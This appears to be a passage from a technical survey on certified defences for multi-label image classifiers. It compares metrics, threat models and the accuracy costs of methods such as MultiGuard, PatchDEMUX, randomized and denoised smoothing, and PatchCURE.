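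Recall does not penalize false positives, and the share of all labels that are certified gives too much weight to absent labels. If an image has 3 of 80 possible labels, a classifier that never predicts any label scores 96% on the second metric, because it is right about the 77 absent labels under any attack.

The certified intersection size does not identify which labels survive, and this can also lower a score. Schuchardt and colleagues compute certified accuracy as the share of outputs that are both correct and certified. Center smoothing, one of the methods they compare, gives only the number of outputs that cannot change, so certified accuracy has to be calculated as if every output that might change were correct. If a classifier is right about 78 of 80 labels and 74 of its outputs cannot change, only 72 correct outputs are guaranteed, because the two wrong ones could be among the 74.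 If the two wrong outputs were known to be among the six that might change, the guarantee would be 74.

Location-aware certification also does not identify which labels survive. Jacob et al. (2024) note that it prevents analysis of individual classes.

### Certifying the exact set

Exact-set certification requires the classifier to return all the true labels and no others under every allowed attack. Jacob and colleagues' general definition of a patch certificate does not specify a performance measure. For single-label classifiers, they use one that is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Applying it to the whole 80-bit string gives exact-set certification.

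PatchDEMUX's certification procedure records success or failure for every label, which is the information an exact-set score requires. An image passes if all 80 labels are successes. *PatchDEMUX* reports precision and recall instead, and the main experiments in *MultiGuard* do not include an exact-set score either.

Joint certificates cannot help when the whole label set must be safe from every attack, because one vulnerable label is enough for failure. This is true even if the attacker would need a different patch location to change a second label.

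The score is also very strict when there are many labels. If each label had an independent 99% chance of being certified, an image would pass 82% of the time with 20 labels and 45% of the time with 80. A failure might mean that the attacker can add one harmless label or that none of the true labels is safe.

For a top-k classifier, the result depends mostly on the list length. MultiGuard returns ten labels on MS-COCO by default, so only images with exactly ten true labels could pass. MuLLoC can prove a related property. If every label is robust, the predicted set cannot change, whether or not it is correct.

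### How averaging can reverse a ranking

Consider two pictures, one with a single true label and one with nine. Two defences certify different numbers of these labels:

| Defence | Certified in the first picture | Certified in the second picture | Recall, micro-averaged | Recall, averaged by picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 of 1 | 3 of 9 | 40% | 67% |
| B | 0 of 1 | 7 of 9 | 70% | 39% |

Defence B scores higher with micro-averaging, which pools the labels from both pictures, because it certifies seven of the ten. Defence A scores higher when both pictures count equally. PatchDEMUX uses micro-averaging. MultiGuard defines its scores as averages over pictures, but its reported numbers fit micro-averaging better.

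Averaging by class gives a third set of results. Jacob and colleagues published both versions for their 2024 system, at a threshold of 0.8:

| Setting | Precision, micro-averaged | Precision, averaged by class | Recall, micro-averaged | Recall, averaged by class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, clean | 88.1% | 87.4% | 79.2% | 76.4% |
| Defended, clean | 92.7% | 90.3% | 61.8% | 58.0% |
| Certified label by label | 47.4% | 39.4% | 38.6% | 33.7% |

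The choice changes the undefended network's precision by less than one point, but it changes certified precision by eight points. Rare labels, which have more weight in the class average, probably account for much of this.

Even the area under a precision-recall curve depends on how the researchers draw the curve. Jacob and colleagues measured it for a ResNet on MS-COCO in both of their papers:

| Area under the curve, out of 100 | 2024 | 2025 |
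|---|---|---|
| Undefended, clean | 80.3 | 87.6 |
| Defended, clean | 76.5 | 81.0 |
| Certified label by label | 37.0 | 34.9 |

The clean scores rose and the certified score fell. The loss in clean accuracy grew from 3.8 to 6.6 points, although both papers used the same masking method with the same number of masks and patch size. The 2025 network's extra training on masked pictures is unlikely to explain these changes, because such training mainly raised certified scores in the transformer experiments, and here the certified score fell.

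The range of thresholds is a more likely cause. The 2024 sweep stopped at 0.99, while the later one went up to 0.99999 and all its curves began at 25% recall. If the 2024 curve for the undefended network began at a higher recall than the curve for the certified network, it left out more of the region where precision is highest.

### The evaluation settings

| | MultiGuard | PatchDEMUX | MuLLoC |
|---|---|---|---|
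| Threat model | Any perturbation with an L2 norm of at most R | Any content in one patch, about 2% of the picture by default | Any picture in a given neighbourhood |
| Datasets | VOC 2007, MS-COCO, NUS-WIDE | MS-COCO, VOC 2007 | Three image datasets, not named in the abstract |
| Test pictures | 500 from each dataset | About 41,000 and 5,000 | Not given in the abstract |
| Prediction rule | The 3 or 10 labels with the most votes | Every label that reaches a threshold | Probably top-k |
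| Metric | Certified precision, recall and F1 for a list of fixed length | Certified precision and recall, and the area under their curve | Which labels are robust |
| Type of guarantee | 99.9% confidence for each picture | Deterministic | Deterministic, sound and complete |

MultiGuard and PatchDEMUX share two datasets but differ in all the other rows of the table. The abstract of *Robustness Verification of Multi-label Neural Network Classifiers* gives results for the verifier's efficiency, which cannot be compared with the certified recall of a defence.

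Whether a guarantee is probabilistic or deterministic makes little difference to the scores. Cohen and colleagues call the certified accuracy of a smoothed classifier "approximate" because some of its certificates may be false. If each of 500 pictures has at most a 0.1% chance of a false certificate, the probability of more than three false ones is about 0.2%. Three false certificates could inflate recall, averaged by picture, by at most 0.6 percentage points. The sampling error from choosing 500 pictures could be much larger, and it also affects scores based on deterministic certificates.

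### Why a radius and a patch area have no common scale

A proof for one of these threat models gives no guarantee under the other, because an L2 radius limits the total size of the changes, while a patch area limits only their location. Jacob and colleagues describe patches as a special case of the L0 threat model, which counts the changed pixels regardless of how much each one changes.

Even a one-pixel patch can be too large for an L2 certificate. Turning a black pixel white changes three colour values from 0 to 1, so the perturbation has an L2 norm of 1.73, which exceeds the maximum radius of about 1.5 for MultiGuard's VOC 2007 defaults. Conversely, a certificate against patches smaller than the picture does not cover even a tiny L2 radius, because a small L2 perturbation can change every pixel.

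The two sets of perturbations also have different shapes. If an attacker may add either of two perturbations with an L2 norm of at most R, the attacker may also add their average. The average of a patch in the top left corner and a patch in the bottom right corner changes both corners, which a single-patch attacker cannot do. *Tight Robustness Certification through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) makes the same distinction for attacks on a few pixels, where the set of allowed changes is not convex, whereas an L2 ball is. Existing verifiers usually rely on linear bounds to handle larger networks, and these bounds describe convex sets. An attack on a few pixels must therefore be handled differently in the proof, as well as measured in a different unit.

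Differences in image resolution also make the numbers hard to compare. If an image's width and height double and each pixel value changes by the same amount as before, the L2 norm of the change doubles, but a patch that covered 2% of the image still covers 2%.

Researchers could match a radius to a patch area by finding values that lower an undefended network's recall equally, but the match would hold only for that network and those attacks. A better patch attack would change the match without changing either certificate.

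### What a comparable report would contain

It is unclear whether any standard robustness benchmark has a multi-label track. *First three years of the international verification of neural networks competition (VNN-COMP)* covers the 2020 to 2022 contests, in which verification programs checked whether given networks met stated specifications. Its summary lists image classification, neural control, reinforcement learning and autonomous systems, but doesn't mention multi-label classification. A contest like this would suit MuLLoC, since all entrants would verify the same networks. It would suit MultiGuard and PatchDEMUX less, because they change how the classifier makes its predictions.

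Comparing those defences would first require them to share a prediction rule. The easiest choice is a threshold for each label, which PatchDEMUX already uses. A smoothed classifier could return every label predicted for more than half of the noisy copies, and the single-label radius would then apply to each label's yes-or-no answer. MultiGuard's theorem would not apply as it stands, because it requires the classifier to return a fixed number of labels.

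Once that rule is fixed, each defence would need three scores on the same images: a clean score without the defence, a clean score with it, and a certified score. Jacob and colleagues report all three, while *MultiGuard* lacks the clean score without the defence. Attacking the complete defended system and scoring the result in the same way would also give an upper bound on its robustness.

Much of the confusion over metrics would disappear if researchers published three counts for each image: the true labels guaranteed to survive an attack, the true labels that might be lost and the false labels that might appear. For MultiGuard, with d true labels and k returned labels, these counts are e, d − e and k − e. Readers could then compute precision, recall and F1 with either kind of averaging. They could also count the images whose label sets are guaranteed to be exactly right, which are those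 where the last two counts are zero.

Breaking results down by label frequency requires more test images than MultiGuard used. In a sample of 500 MS-COCO images, a label appears in about 18 to 23 images on average, depending on which published count of labels per image is right, and a rare label may not appear at all. The breakdown should also use label-by-label certificates, since a joint certificate often doesn't identify which labels are guaranteed to remain in the prediction.

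Results by object size would help explain the certified gap of patch defences. The annotations in MS-COCO and VOC record where each object is, so researchers could separate objects that a single patch can cover from larger ones. If most failures involved objects that fit under the patch, a better proof could do little to narrow the gap. Failures on much larger objects would suggest a weakness in the masks, the network or the proof.

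## Why guarantees cost clean accuracy and what reduces the cost

Certified defences add noise to an image or hide parts of it, combine many predictions by a fixed rule, and often need a network trained on images altered in the same way. Each step can lower accuracy on unaltered images. Most of the evidence on how large these losses are and how to reduce them comes from single-label classifiers.

### Where the accuracy goes

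Noise hides small objects before large ones because averaging over an object's pixels reduces random noise, and a large object has more pixels to average. Suppose a cup differs from the table behind it by 0.2 in brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, and σ is 0.5. If the cup covers 10 by 10 pixels, averaging reduces the noise to 0.05, a quarter of the difference. If it covers 3 by 3 pixels, the noise is still about 0.17, nearly as large as the difference, so the cup is hard to tell from chance variation.

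Cohen and colleagues point out that, for the same reason, a picture tolerates more noise at higher resolution. Averaging each block of 4 by 4 pixels shrinks a 224 by 224 picture to 56 by 56 and reduces noise of 0.5 to 0.125. A classifier that takes larger pictures may therefore find more small objects under noise, if the camera recorded enough detail.

Masks remove all the information in the area they cover, but they cover only one or two places at a time. The PatchDEMUX results suggested that they reduce clean accuracy mainly for objects that fit under a single mask.

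Voting can recover some of the accuracy lost to noise. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) uses a second network to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it. Its classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, correctly classifies 97.9% of unaltered pictures. At σ = 0.25, it correctly classifies about 85% of single denoised copies, and voting over many copies raises this to 88.1%. At σ = 0.5, voting raises accuracy from about 72% to 77.0%.

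Voting can omit labels that the network detects in only a minority of noisy copies. If the network detects *cup* in 40% of the copies, a majority vote omits it, even if the network always detects it in the clean image. A top-k list includes it only if fewer than k other labels get more votes. When each image has one label, the correct class may need only more votes than the incorrect ones, but in a crowded scene small objects also compete with large objects that are present.

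Training on noisy or denoised images reduces these losses, but changing the network this way can itself lower accuracy. Carlini and colleagues fine-tuned the CIFAR-10 classifier on denoised images, which raised its smoothed accuracy at σ = 0.25 from 88.1% to 91.2%, still 6.7 points below the original network's accuracy on clean images. In Fischer and colleagues' segmentation experiments, most of the loss came from replacing the ordinary network with one trained on noisy images.

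### Why the certified gap can be much larger than the clean cost

A classifier gets credit for clean accuracy if it is right about one picture. For certified accuracy, it has to be right about every picture the attacker could produce, and the proof has to establish this from limited information. With smoothing, that means the right class must win by a much wider margin. Carlini and colleagues report these ImageNet results at σ = 0.5:

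| Certified radius | Share of noisy copies that must get the right class | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | more than 50% | 77.1% |
| 0.5 | more than 84.1% | 67.8% |
| 1.0 | more than 97.7% | 54.3% |
| 1.5 | more than 99.87% | 38.1% |

The shares follow from the radius formula. A picture classified correctly on 80% of its copies counts toward clean accuracy, but not toward certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5. The undefended classifier scores 88.6%, so the loss in clean accuracy is 11.5 points, while the certified gap at a radius of 1.5 is 39 points.

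The contrast is stronger for patches. According to *PatchCURE*, PatchCleanser lowers clean accuracy on ImageNet by only about one point, but its certified accuracy is more than 20 points below its clean accuracy. With 36 masks, a certificate requires 666 correct predictions. If the network were right on 99.9% of mask pairs and its errors were independent, it would be right on all 666 only 51% of the time. Real errors cluster on the pairs that hide the object, so certification succeeds more often than this estimate.

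Part of the gap arises because the proof can underestimate the safe distance. Cohen and colleagues show that for a linear base classifier, the certified radius equals the distance to the decision boundary. A deep network's boundary is not flat, so the true safe distance may be larger than the certified radius.

### A problem in which accuracy and robustness conflict

Better proofs would narrow the certified gap without changing the classifier. Better training could also remove the loss of clean accuracy, but only if a single classifier can be both accurate and robust. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a problem for which no such classifier exists.

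Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 numbers that the classifier uses to predict y. The first number equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. The other d numbers are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

Any one of these weak numbers is almost useless for predicting y, but their average predicts it well. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the average has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches y about 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses the average is therefore more accurate than one that uses the first number, which is right 95% of the time.

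An attacker can now change every number by up to 2η, or 0.06. This is far too little to change the sign of the first number, but it is enough to move the mean of the weak numbers from ηy to −ηy. The average then gives the wrong label about 99.9% of the time.

Combining the two kinds of evidence does not solve the problem. After the attack, a typical +1 example has +1 as its first number and weak numbers that indicate −1. It looks exactly like an unaltered −1 example whose first number is wrong, so the classifier has to treat both the same way. The evidence conflicts in 5% of unaltered examples and 95% of attacked ones. If the classifier uses the first number to decide these cases, it gains accuracy under attack and loses it on clean data.

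The resulting theorem limits accuracy under attack to at most (0.95/0.05)·e, or 19e, for any classifier with a clean error rate of e. Accuracy under attack is therefore at most 19% when clean accuracy is 99%, and at most 76% when it is 96%. A classifier that uses only the first number has 95% accuracy both on clean inputs and under attack. More training data cannot remove this limit, because it applies even to a classifier built with exact knowledge of the distribution.

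Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in real images. Adversarial training raised clean accuracy when they had few training images, most clearly for handwritten digits, but lowered it when they used the full training sets. They suggest that ordinary networks rely on many weak features that an attacker can reverse, and that robust networks cannot use them.

### The reply from separated classes

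Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reply that real image datasets are r-separated and the constructed problem is not. Classes are r-separated if any two pictures from different classes are at least 2r apart. A classifier can then assign each picture to the class with the closest possible member. An attacker who moves a picture by less than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the classifier still labels it correctly.

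In the L∞ norm, the closest two CIFAR-10 training pictures from different classes are 0.212 apart, almost seven times the usual attack bound of 0.031. For SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, leaving out three duplicate or very noisy examples gives a distance of 0.094, three times the bound. The classes in the constructed problem are not separated, because the normal distributions are unbounded and the first number is sometimes wrong.

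The two results are compatible because accuracy and robustness conflict for some kinds of data, and the benchmark pictures don't seem to be one of them. But building the classifier in the proof requires knowing every picture that could belong to each class, and a separated sample does not guarantee that unseen pictures are separated too. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the second limit, although they expect close pictures from different classes to be rare.

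Their experiments suggest that current training methods cause much of the loss in clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network was right on 93.8% of clean test pictures and 0% of attacked ones. TRADES, a training method that discourages large changes in the output near each training picture, gave 84.5% and 48.6%. The TRADES network was right on 98.9% of its clean training pictures, so it fit them well but generalized poorly. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, helped on SVHN. In one setting of TRADES, it raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. An ordinary network with dropout was still more accurate on clean pictures, at 96.7%.

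*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also attributes the difficulty to generalization. It studies networks with a built-in limit on how fast their outputs can change, which makes certification take little computation, and stresses that robust classification depends heavily on the amount of training data. This makes the loss of clean accuracy look more like a practical problem than a fundamental limit, but solving it may take far more labelled images than ordinary training does.

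### When several labels share one picture

Yang and colleagues assume that each picture belongs to exactly one class. Their proof still works for several labels if applied to one label at a time. For the label *cup*, the two classes are pictures with a cup and pictures without one. If the two classes are separated for every label, each label has a robust and accurate classifier, and together these classifiers return the exact set of labels even under attack.

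Whether the classes are separated depends on the threat model. Consider two photographs that are identical except that one contains a small cup, which changes each colour value it covers by 0.2. The L∞ distance between them is 0.2 even if the cup covers a single pixel, so small objects cause no difficulty in that norm. The L2 distance does depend on size:

| L2 radius | Distance needed between the photographs | Smallest cup that provides it |
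|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 9 pixels |
| 1.0 | 2 | 34 pixels |
| 3.0 | 6 | 300 pixels |

At the radii in the MultiGuard experiments, most recognizable objects are large enough. If a classifier only had to tell these two photographs apart, smoothing would lose nothing, because a flat boundary halfway between them would certify the full distance. A real network has to search the whole picture for cups of every shape and colour, and noise gives it many chances to miss one or to see one that isn't there. For small L2 perturbations, the loss of clean accuracy therefore seems to come from the difficulty of learning this search, and the task itself does not rule out being both accurate and robust.

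The reply fails for patches, because a patch that covers the cup can turn either photograph into the other. PatchDEMUX faces the same conflict with small objects. Even having two cups in different places may not be enough to avoid it. An attacker can produce the same picture of one cup by painting over the other cup or by adding a cup to the empty table. A robust classifier would have to report a cup in that picture if the original had two cups, and no cup if the original was the empty table.

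Such pairs may be rare in MS-COCO, whose photographs come from many different scenes, but they are common for a fixed camera, which records the same table with and without a cup. A photo collection could therefore be well separated in a test like the one Yang and colleagues ran, even though the camera's pictures are not. Annotation errors would also break the separation, for example if two copies of one photograph had different labels.

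### Shrinking regions and high dimension

Smoothing may not produce an accurate and robust classifier even where one exists. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) show in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* that smoothing with strong noise shrinks the decision region of a class, the set of images the classifier assigns to that class, if the region is bounded or narrow.

The simplest case is a classifier that predicts one class inside a ball of radius 1 and a second class everywhere else. In d dimensions, Gaussian noise has a typical length of about σ√d. Once this length exceeds 1, more than half of the noisy copies of even the central point fall outside the ball, and the smoothed classifier never predicts the first class. This happens at σ = 0.65 in 3 dimensions and at σ = 0.14 in 50.

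The set of possible pictures also grows with the number of pixels, so high resolution alone does not make smoothing fail. Mohapatra and colleagues calculate that if a class's region lies within the ball that contains all ordinary pictures, the class cannot be certified anywhere once σ reaches 0.708, whatever the dimension. Some classifiers still work at σ = 1 because a network's regions can extend far beyond ordinary pictures, and training with noise helps to enlarge them.

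The shrinkage affects some classes much more than others. These are the average results for CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with noise of the same strength:

| Noise level σ | Accuracy on the weakest class | Accuracy on the strongest class | Mean certified radius, with errors counted as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 0.51 |
| 1.0 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 0.50 |
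| 3.0 | 1.2% | 41.0% | 0.32 |

Beyond σ = 0.5, the added errors outweigh the larger radii. Training on ten noisy copies of each image instead of one raised accuracy on the weakest class at σ = 1 from 22% to 28%, but 50 copies lowered it to 3%. Without any noise training, accuracy at σ = 0.5 was zero for more than three quarters of the classes on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

A multi-label classifier may show the same pattern across its labels. A label such as *fork* depends on small details, so its region is probably narrow in many directions, while a person often fills much of the picture. To detect this, researchers would have to report clean recall for each label at each noise level.

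High dimension is a more serious obstacle for L∞ attacks. Mohapatra and colleagues cite impossibility results from 2020 by Blum and colleagues, Kumar and colleagues, and others. Smoothing with 100,000 copies certifies an L2 radius of at most about 3.8σ. An L∞ attack of 8 steps on a 224 by 224 picture has an L2 norm of about 12, so covering it would require a σ of at least 3.2. That is more than three times the full range of pixel values, and hardly any object would remain recognizable under that much noise.

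### Removing the noise before classification

A network that removes noise lets the defender keep an ordinary classifier. Salman and colleagues introduced this method, called denoised smoothing, in 2020. Carlini and colleagues improved the results in 2022 by using a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove Gaussian noise of many strengths from images.

The denoiser is designed for an image scaled by √α plus noise of variance 1 − α, where α depends on the step of the generation process. The defence finds the step at which (1 − α)/α equals σ², rescales the noisy copy to match, runs the denoiser once and classifies the result. The certificate remains valid because the smoothing theorem holds for any base classifier, including the denoiser and classifier combined.

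Carlini and colleagues collected the best published ImageNet results for each method. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy:

| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training with noise (Cohen and colleagues, 2019) | 67% / 49% | 57% / 37% | 44% / 12% |
| Denoised smoothing (2020) | 60% / 33% | 38% / 14% | not reported |
| Consistency training (2020) | 55% / 50% | 55% / 44% | 41% / 17% |
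| MACER (2020) | 68% / 57% | 64% / 43% | 48% / 14% |
| DRT, an ensemble method (2021) | 52% / 47% | 55% / 44% | 50% / 23% |
| Diffusion model and classifier (2022) | 83% / 71% | 77% / 54% | 60% / 13% |

At small radii, the diffusion model improved both scores by a wide margin. Part of the gain comes from the classifier, a 305-million-parameter transformer trained on extra data, whereas Cohen and colleagues used a ResNet-50. At a radius of 3.0, however, its certified accuracy is lower than that of several older methods. Carlini and colleagues suspect that when the noise is very strong, the diffusion model adds content that was not in the original image, which can make the image look like another class.

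Running the diffusion model step by step, as image generators normally do, produced sharper pictures with more invented detail, and classifiers did worse on them. It also takes longer because the number of steps grows with the noise level, as *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) explains. A more advanced procedure that adds no fresh noise did better than a single step. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1, it raised one classifier's accuracy on denoised pictures from 35.8% to 53.8%, but it needed 35 runs of the model per picture.

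The covariate shift in the 2025 paper's title is the difference between denoised images and the images the classifier was trained on. One remedy is to train the classifier further on denoised images. For a CIFAR-10 network without extra data, this raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 55.7% to 63.8%, and clean accuracy from 83.8% to 85.9%. *Beyond Classification* (2025) places a general vision model behind the denoiser, adds a small output network for each task, and studies how noise and attacks affect tasks other than classification.

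Carlini and colleagues tested only single-label datasets. MultiGuard could use the same design without a new proof, because its theorem also holds for any base classifier. The classifier would have to return k' labels for each denoised copy, preferably after further training on denoised multi-label images. The denoiser might also need training on crowded scenes, because if it blurs away a cup or turns a shadow into a bowl, the vote loses a true label or gains a false one. Computation could also be an obstacle, since Carlini and colleagues report 1.5 seconds per image for one pass through their ImageNet system, and at that rate MultiGuard's 1,000 copies would take 25 minutes per image.

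### Better training under noise

Cohen and colleagues suspected that training could optimize certified accuracy directly instead of only adding noise. MACER did this by training for larger certified radii. On ImageNet, it raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 by eight points and clean accuracy by one, so training with noise alone had not reached the best possible trade-off between the two.

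A small certified gap can come with a large loss of clean accuracy. Consistency training, which encourages a network to give similar answers on different noisy copies of an image, had a gap of only five points at that radius. But its clean accuracy was 12 points lower than with ordinary noise training, and its certified accuracy was only one point higher.

The ImageNet and CIFAR-10 results for these methods are all for single-label classification. *MultiGuard* trained its base classifiers with ordinary noise and the asymmetric loss. MACER would need a new training target for several labels, because the certified intersection size is a whole number that usually stays the same when the network changes slightly. The difference between the two sides of MultiGuard's condition would be a better target, since it varies continuously with the label probabilities. Consistency training could compare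 each label's scores across noisy copies, with extra weight on true labels so that the many absent ones do not dominate.

Large pretrained models may need less retraining. Shamshad and colleagues adapt a medical vision-language model to noise through small additions, leaving the model itself unchanged. One version learns prompts for both the image and the text from a few examples. The other uses no labels and adjusts the image side for each test picture by making the predictions on noisy copies more confident. They report higher certified accuracy than earlier methods while keeping clean performance high. An earlier version that adapted only the text prompts performed poorly under strong noise. For X-rays that show several diseases, the model would have to return several labels per noisy copy and use a certificate like MultiGuard's.

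### Adjusting the effort to the picture

Some pictures need more noisy copies than others. The ImageNet classifier of Cohen and colleagues abstained on 12% of pictures with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. A system could start with 100 copies and add more only while the result is unclear. On these figures, it would reach the 1% abstention rate with an average of about 570 copies per picture, or somewhat more because each extra check uses up part of the allowed error probability.

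This mainly saves time, but it can also give higher accuracy than using few copies for every picture. With 100 copies, the classifier was right on 65% of pictures, compared with 67% for the full procedure.

Changing the noise level from picture to picture is harder to justify, because the proof assumes the same σ for the original and the altered picture. If σ depended on the picture, an attacker could change the noise level by altering the picture. ACES, a method from 2022, instead chooses between a robust classifier and a more accurate one for each picture. This choice must also be robust, since an attacker could otherwise direct a picture to the less robust classifier. ACES's best ImageNet result at a radius of 0.5 was 63.8% clean and 54.0% certified accuracy.

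*MultiGuard* used a fixed number of noisy copies of each image and one noise level per experiment. With several labels, sampling would have to continue until even the closest decision about which labels to include was settled, so stopping early would probably save fewer samples in crowded scenes. A multi-label version of ACES would need to choose separately for each label or prove that a single choice for the whole image is stable.

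### PatchCURE's balance of accuracy, robustness and speed

The third drawback of patch defences, after lost accuracy and incomplete certificates, is computation. *PatchCURE* reports that the most accurate defences need 10 to 100 times as much computation as an undefended network, while earlier fast ones scored at least 30 points lower. It attributes the difference to the receptive field, the part of the image that influences one of the network's internal features.

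Defences with small receptive fields are fast because they run most of the network only once. But PatchGuard, an early example, reached only 54.6% clean accuracy on ImageNet, where standard networks exceed 80%. PatchCleanser keeps large receptive fields and is more accurate, but has to run the whole network on every masked picture.

PatchCURE combines the two designs by splitting the network at the layer whose output it masks. The layers before the split run once and have small receptive fields, so a patch corrupts only part of their output. If features are s pixels apart and each depends on r pixels, a patch p pixels wide can affect at most

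⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉

features in a row. One version divides a 224-pixel-wide picture into 14 vertical strips, each 16 pixels wide, and processes them separately in the early layers. A patch 32 pixels wide, about 2% of the picture, can then affect at most three strips. A mask over three neighbouring strips removes all its influence.

The position of the split controls the trade-off between speed and accuracy. If the split comes before the first layer, PatchCURE is the same as PatchCleanser. If it comes after the last main layer, only a small final layer runs many times, and the defence is about as fast as an undefended network. Near that speed, PatchCURE had clean and certified accuracy 16 to 23 points higher than earlier defences. Positions in between give intermediate results, so a user can choose the most accurate version that is fast enough.

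*PatchCURE* reports results only for single-label datasets. Since PatchDEMUX can build on any certified single-label patch defence, a multi-label version of PatchCURE would mainly need a score for each label in the final layers and a certificate for each yes-or-no answer. Location-aware certification would also need to track which patch positions each feature mask covers. The speedup could be large, because PatchDEMUX takes about 180 times as long as its undefended network.

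Small objects might be harder to recognize, however. A mask over three of the 14 strips hides a fifth of the picture, compared with 8% for each of PatchDEMUX's usual square masks, and runs from top to bottom. One such strip mask could hide several cups stacked on a shelf, whereas a square mask would leave some visible. Smaller square groups of features would avoid this, but each feature would then be computed from less of the surrounding scene.
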